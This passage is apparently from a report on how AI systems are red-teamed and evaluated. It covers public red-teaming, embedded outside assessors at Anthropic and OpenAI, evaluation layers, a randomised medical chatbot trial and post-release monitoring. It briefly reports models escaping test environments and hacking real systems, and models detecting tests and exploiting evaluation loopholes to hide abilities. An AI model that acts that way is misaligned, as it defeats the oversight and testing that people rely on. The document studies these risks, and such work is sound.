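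In later work from the same research institute, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) examined what role the public should have, drawing on 26 interviews and observations of three public red-teaming events. They ask who gets to define problematic behaviour, and whether the public is something to protect or "a resource being used". *Experimental Publics* distinguishes instrumental feedback, roughly using people to find flaws, from deliberative feedback, roughly letting them debate what should count as a flaw. A visitor who completes one short task at a convention is mostly giving instrumental feedback. Feffer and colleagues noted that none of their six cases had given a crowd both open-ended instructions and ample resources.

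In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie and colleagues (2024) also want computer scientists and social scientists to study the values behind red-teaming, the labour it takes and the harm it may do to the people who perform it. They treat content moderation as a precedent.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes widening the exercise further to include the developer's processes and incentives and the conditions in which people will use the product. This would address much of the critics' complaint about missing context. But it would also make "red-teaming" an even vaguer term, so a regulator who required it would know even less about what a company had to do. Calling the additional work an audit or an impact assessment seems clearer.

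Public participation also has a limit, whoever is on the team. Data & Society points out that red-teaming, even when done well, doesn't provide enforceable rights or democratic control over technology. A participant can report that a benefit agency's chatbot gives bad answers, but can't decide that the agency should hire more staff instead.

### Assessors inside the companies

Singh and colleagues found that red-teaming can work better on systems still in development than on finished ones, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI*. Events in 2026 led safety researchers to a similar view. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments and in some cases hacked into real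 systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the controls and norms around a model as on the model itself, such as whether a company monitors all its uses of the model and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Selbst and colleagues made a similar argument in 2019, though about courts rather than AI developers.

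Both leading US developers have since let in outside assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a six-member team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, was receiving "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team can publish its conclusions without a company veto, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings.

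METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee that the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers, but acknowledged that they make METR's work hard for others to verify.

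The assessors can still disagree with the company in public. In a companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers learn more from such a review than from a company's assurance that it has red-teamed a model, although they must trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see.

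OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with limited access and the right to explain those limits publicly. Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme's access appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

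These arrangements address several of Feffer and colleagues' complaints, particularly those about short exercises and undisclosed limits, but they do much less to address the critics' concern with social impact. The assessors are studying whether models deceive people or escape control, and how quickly AI is speeding up research, rather than discrimination or lost benefits. They can observe how a developer behaves, but not how a court or a bank will use the model.

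Testing has also begun to delay releases. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that detects attempts to use a model for harm. CyberScoop quotes him as writing that the company found the classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company separately postponed training its next model by at least six weeks as a precaution, not in response to an incident.

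The release pause delayed some launches at a cost to the company, so it is a counterexample to the idea that developers test only for show. However, Amodei does not attribute the pause to red-teaming in particular in his statement, and Anthropic decides when the classifiers are good enough. The pause also addresses only misuse. A better classifier might stop someone from getting help with a cyber-attack, but it would not stop a bank's assistant from giving an honest customer bad advice.

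## What can be assessed before a general-purpose model is released

When a developer decides whether to release a general-purpose model, nobody yet knows all the ways people will use it. The developer can already observe some of the model's social impacts, but others appear only when people use it, or when a large part of society does.

### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts evaluations by how much context they include. Capability evaluation examines the AI system alone, including its training data and filters. Human interaction evaluation examines people using the system, and systemic impact evaluation examines the institutions, economy and environment around it. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues all worked at Google DeepMind and built on Selbst and colleagues' paper, so at least some researchers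 at a leading developer knew the critics' argument.

The researchers' main worked example is misinformation. At the capability layer, testers can check before release how often a model's statements are false, for instance by comparing them with Wikipedia. The result is a poor guide to harm, because a video of a cat scuba diving is false but deceives nobody, while a real photograph can mislead many people if someone attaches a false claim to it.

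At the human interaction layer, researchers show the material to volunteers and measure what they believe afterwards. Earlier experiments of this kind found that people believe misinformation more readily in video than in text, and that labelling some content as fake can make people trust unlabelled content more. No test of the model would reveal this side effect of a safeguard. A developer could also run such experiments before release, although they take more time and money than a benchmark.

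At the systemic layer, researchers examine whether false content spreads and whether people lose trust in the news. In May 2023, an AI-generated image led several news outlets to falsely report an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market briefly fell. The model produced one believable picture, and the rest depended on Twitter users, editors and traders. Weidinger and colleagues think that developers can anticipate such harms before release but that researchers can measure them only afterwards, because the effects take many users and some time to appear. One study they cite compared activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, between places with different levels of access to an AI system.

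*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes what can be evaluated in a base system, meaning a model and its components without a particular application, from what can be evaluated only in society, such as effects on inequality, jobs or people's autonomy. It lists seven categories to evaluate in the base system: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, privacy, financial cost, environmental cost, and the labour of people who label data and moderate content.

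A few of these impacts happen while the company is making the model. If moderators have to read disturbing material for low pay, the harm occurs before release, and the developer can investigate it without forecasting anything. The developer can also measure the electricity used in a training run, but the emissions depend on the local power grid, and the energy the model consumes after release depends on how many people use it.

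### What developers and researchers test

Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation of generative AI they could find up to October 2023. Of these, 85.6% concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact, according to Weidinger and Isaac's summary, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (2023). Rauh, Marchal and colleagues extended the search to December 2023 and found the same pattern in more than 200 evaluations (*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, 2024). Even the capability tests were narrow. Of 95 evaluations of stereotyping and toxic content, 23% measured whether a model associates certain jobs with men or women.

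These figures are three years old and count published methods regardless of quality or how widely they were used. A single large trial with users could be worth more than dozens of benchmarks.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers published when they released their models. It used the seven base-system categories from Solaiman and colleagues and excluded effects on society, which depend on how people deploy a model. A developer could therefore have scored well without studying any users. Yet the reports were sparse and often superficial, and coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined over time.

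The 2026 version of *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compares these reports with 248 evaluation sources from third parties and finds that the third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But outsiders can't authoritatively report where the training data came from, what the model cost or how the company treated its moderators. Interviews with developers suggested that companies give such disclosures low priority unless they help to sell the product or a regulator requires them.

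So missing context is only part of the problem. Developers also leave out social impacts that they could assess with no context at all, and asking them to study courts and banks would not fix that. (They may have run tests that they did not publish, since the study could only examine reports.)

Developers themselves run most of the tests they disclose. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' system cards, and some received funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

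### What a test with people adds

The clearest evidence for the human interaction layer comes from medicine. In 2026, Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, and colleagues published a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the public. Participants read descriptions of patients drawn from ten medical scenarios. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use their usual sources.

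When tested without users, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, as Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) recount in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*. The control group did better than the chatbot users at this task, according to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*. The models were much less accurate at choosing the level of care, which matters more to a sick person. They chose correctly 56.3% of the time on their own, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

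Participants often did not give the models important details. The models' replies frequently included the right condition, but participants did not include it in their final answers. Sivanathan and colleagues put much of the blame on the models, because a doctor would have asked for the missing details.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose a measure that fits this trial well. They define the utility of an AI system as a change in what a person can do:

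U = C(after) − C(before)

Here C is a set of measures of the person's capability, such as the quality of their decisions. "Before" can also mean what the person would manage without the system. By this measure, the chatbots had roughly zero utility for choosing care and negative utility for naming conditions, although the score of 94.9% would have suggested a large gain.

Neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. A likely reason is that language models playing users are easier to help than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 non-medical tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and complained less when a conversation went wrong.

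Simulation is still attractive because it is cheap. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten leading models. A language model then judged whether each tested model had behaved in ways that experts consider good or bad for users, such as helping a student reason through homework or doing it for them. The models avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the relevant tests. ImpactBench measures how models behave rather than what happens to people, but it could help a developer choose which behaviours to study in a trial with real users.

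The medical trial has its own limits. Its participants were not ill, and someone with real chest pain might use a chatbot differently. The three models are also old by now, and the evidence on newer ones comes mostly from tests without the public:

- Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 written cases to 22 versions of ChatGPT. The best version was right 74% of the time, and newer versions were not better overall.
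- Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026 with scripted patients who began with a vague complaint. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model recommended home care before the patient had answered a single question. A short instruction to ask questions first reduced this to 0 of 12.
- *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) responded to a finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. More natural conversations raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, and part of the problem was that the original test had forced the model to answer with a single letter.

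The last result is a warning that an artificial test can also make a model look worse than it is. The result from Hua and colleagues is encouraging because it suggests that a company could fix part of the problem with a few lines of text and check the fix without recruiting anyone. But they used only four cases, and the instruction did not reliably get the models to ask about the decisive facts. In one case, a patient who blamed their vomiting on food poisoning was a diabetic who had skipped insulin. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply.

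Google researchers ran a randomised study with people, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), but their assistant helped patients prepare for an appointment they already had. None of these studies repeats the original trial with current models. The gap between the models and their users may have narrowed since that trial, and only another trial with people could show by how much.

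### What a model cannot do

Tests without context are most useful when a model fails them. If a model cannot do something however people prompt it, no court, bank or criminal will be able to make it do so, and the developer can establish this without knowing who the users will be.

If a harm can happen only when a model has a certain ability, the probability of the harm can't be higher than the probability that the model has that ability. If thorough tests leave only a 1% chance that it does, the risk of that harm is at most 1% in every setting. A fairness score can't support a conclusion this strong.

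The argument depends on four conditions. The testers must try at least as hard as any later user, including by using extra training and software tools. The model must not hide its ability during the test. It must be impossible to add the missing ability after release, for example by updating the model or connecting it to another system. And the harm must require that ability.

The second condition is getting harder to meet. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected.

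Even a perfect test becomes less reassuring as models improve. If there is a 95% chance that a model has the dangerous ability, the developer can conclude from the test only that the risk is at most 95%. The real risk may still be tiny, but the developer has to show this by other means. Bengio and colleagues report that this happened in 2025, when several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards.

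METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report concerned misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, there will be less reason to think the risk is low as models become more capable, unless the other evidence improves. That evidence has to cover how a model behaves in use and how well the company monitors it, which pushes safety researchers towards the kind of evidence that ethics and fairness researchers wanted.

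An upper bound on a model's capabilities does little to address the critics' concerns. It limits what a model can do through skill, such as imitating a voice well enough for fraud, but it doesn't rule out harm from the model's mistakes. MIDAS harmed people because it was bad at detecting fraud, and a less capable system could have accused even more innocent people.

### What becomes visible only after release

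Some effects don't exist until people respond to the model. In the ripple effect trap, for instance, judges change their behaviour once they start receiving risk scores. A hospital might give its nurses more patients because an assistant saves them time, and no test of the assistant would reveal that decision in advance.

Other effects depend on scale. A job applicant who uses a chatbot to write a better cover letter gains an advantage, but employers may stop reading cover letters if every applicant does the same. A trial with a few hundred applicants would then have found a benefit that disappeared once the chatbot was widely used. Weidinger and colleagues warn that small pilots can mislead in this way.

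A developer can list likely applications and test the riskiest ones first, which is sensible, but it can't test uses that nobody has foreseen.

Weidinger and colleagues connect these problems to Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change early on, when people know least about its effects. The dilemma is somewhat less severe for software because developers can update it.

One proposed answer is staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a small group and widens access gradually. This lets researchers study how real institutions use the model while few people are at risk. It works best if early access is assigned at random. If half of a group of hospitals receive an assistant in January and the rest in July, researchers can compare the two halves during the months between, much as the Dane County trial compared cases with and without a risk score. But findings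 from the early hospitals may not apply to a school or a court, and a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot withdraw them.

Monitoring after release covers far more people and can reveal unforeseen uses. Its main weakness is that it rarely shows what caused what. A company can see that a user asked about chest pain, but usually can't see whether the user went to hospital or what they would have done without the chatbot. The evidence may also come too late for people the model has already harmed.

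The last answer is for each deployer to assess its own product. Weidinger and Isaac give the main responsibility for testing capability to developers, for human interaction to the companies that build applications, and for systemic impact to governments and other outside groups. This assigns each task to those who can see the relevant facts. A bank, for example, knows its customers and can check whether they understand its assistant's advice. But a small charity that uses the same model may have nobody who can run a trial, and an employer that assesses only its own screening tool can't detect algorithmic monoculture.

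These answers work better together. Developers could test for flaws that would matter almost anywhere and tell deployers what they found, deployers could run trials with their own users, and public bodies could look for effects across many deployers. The weak point is sharing results between these groups, because a bank, for example, can't build on tests that the developer never published.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers the developer's share of this work. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories document their models, including the energy used in training. Those with the most advanced models also commit to assessing systemic risks before release, often with outside evaluators, and to monitoring the models and reporting serious incidents afterwards. They must always assess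 four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four, although they must also consider whether their models pose other large-scale risks, including to fundamental rights. A bank or a court that uses one of these models has no duties under the code.
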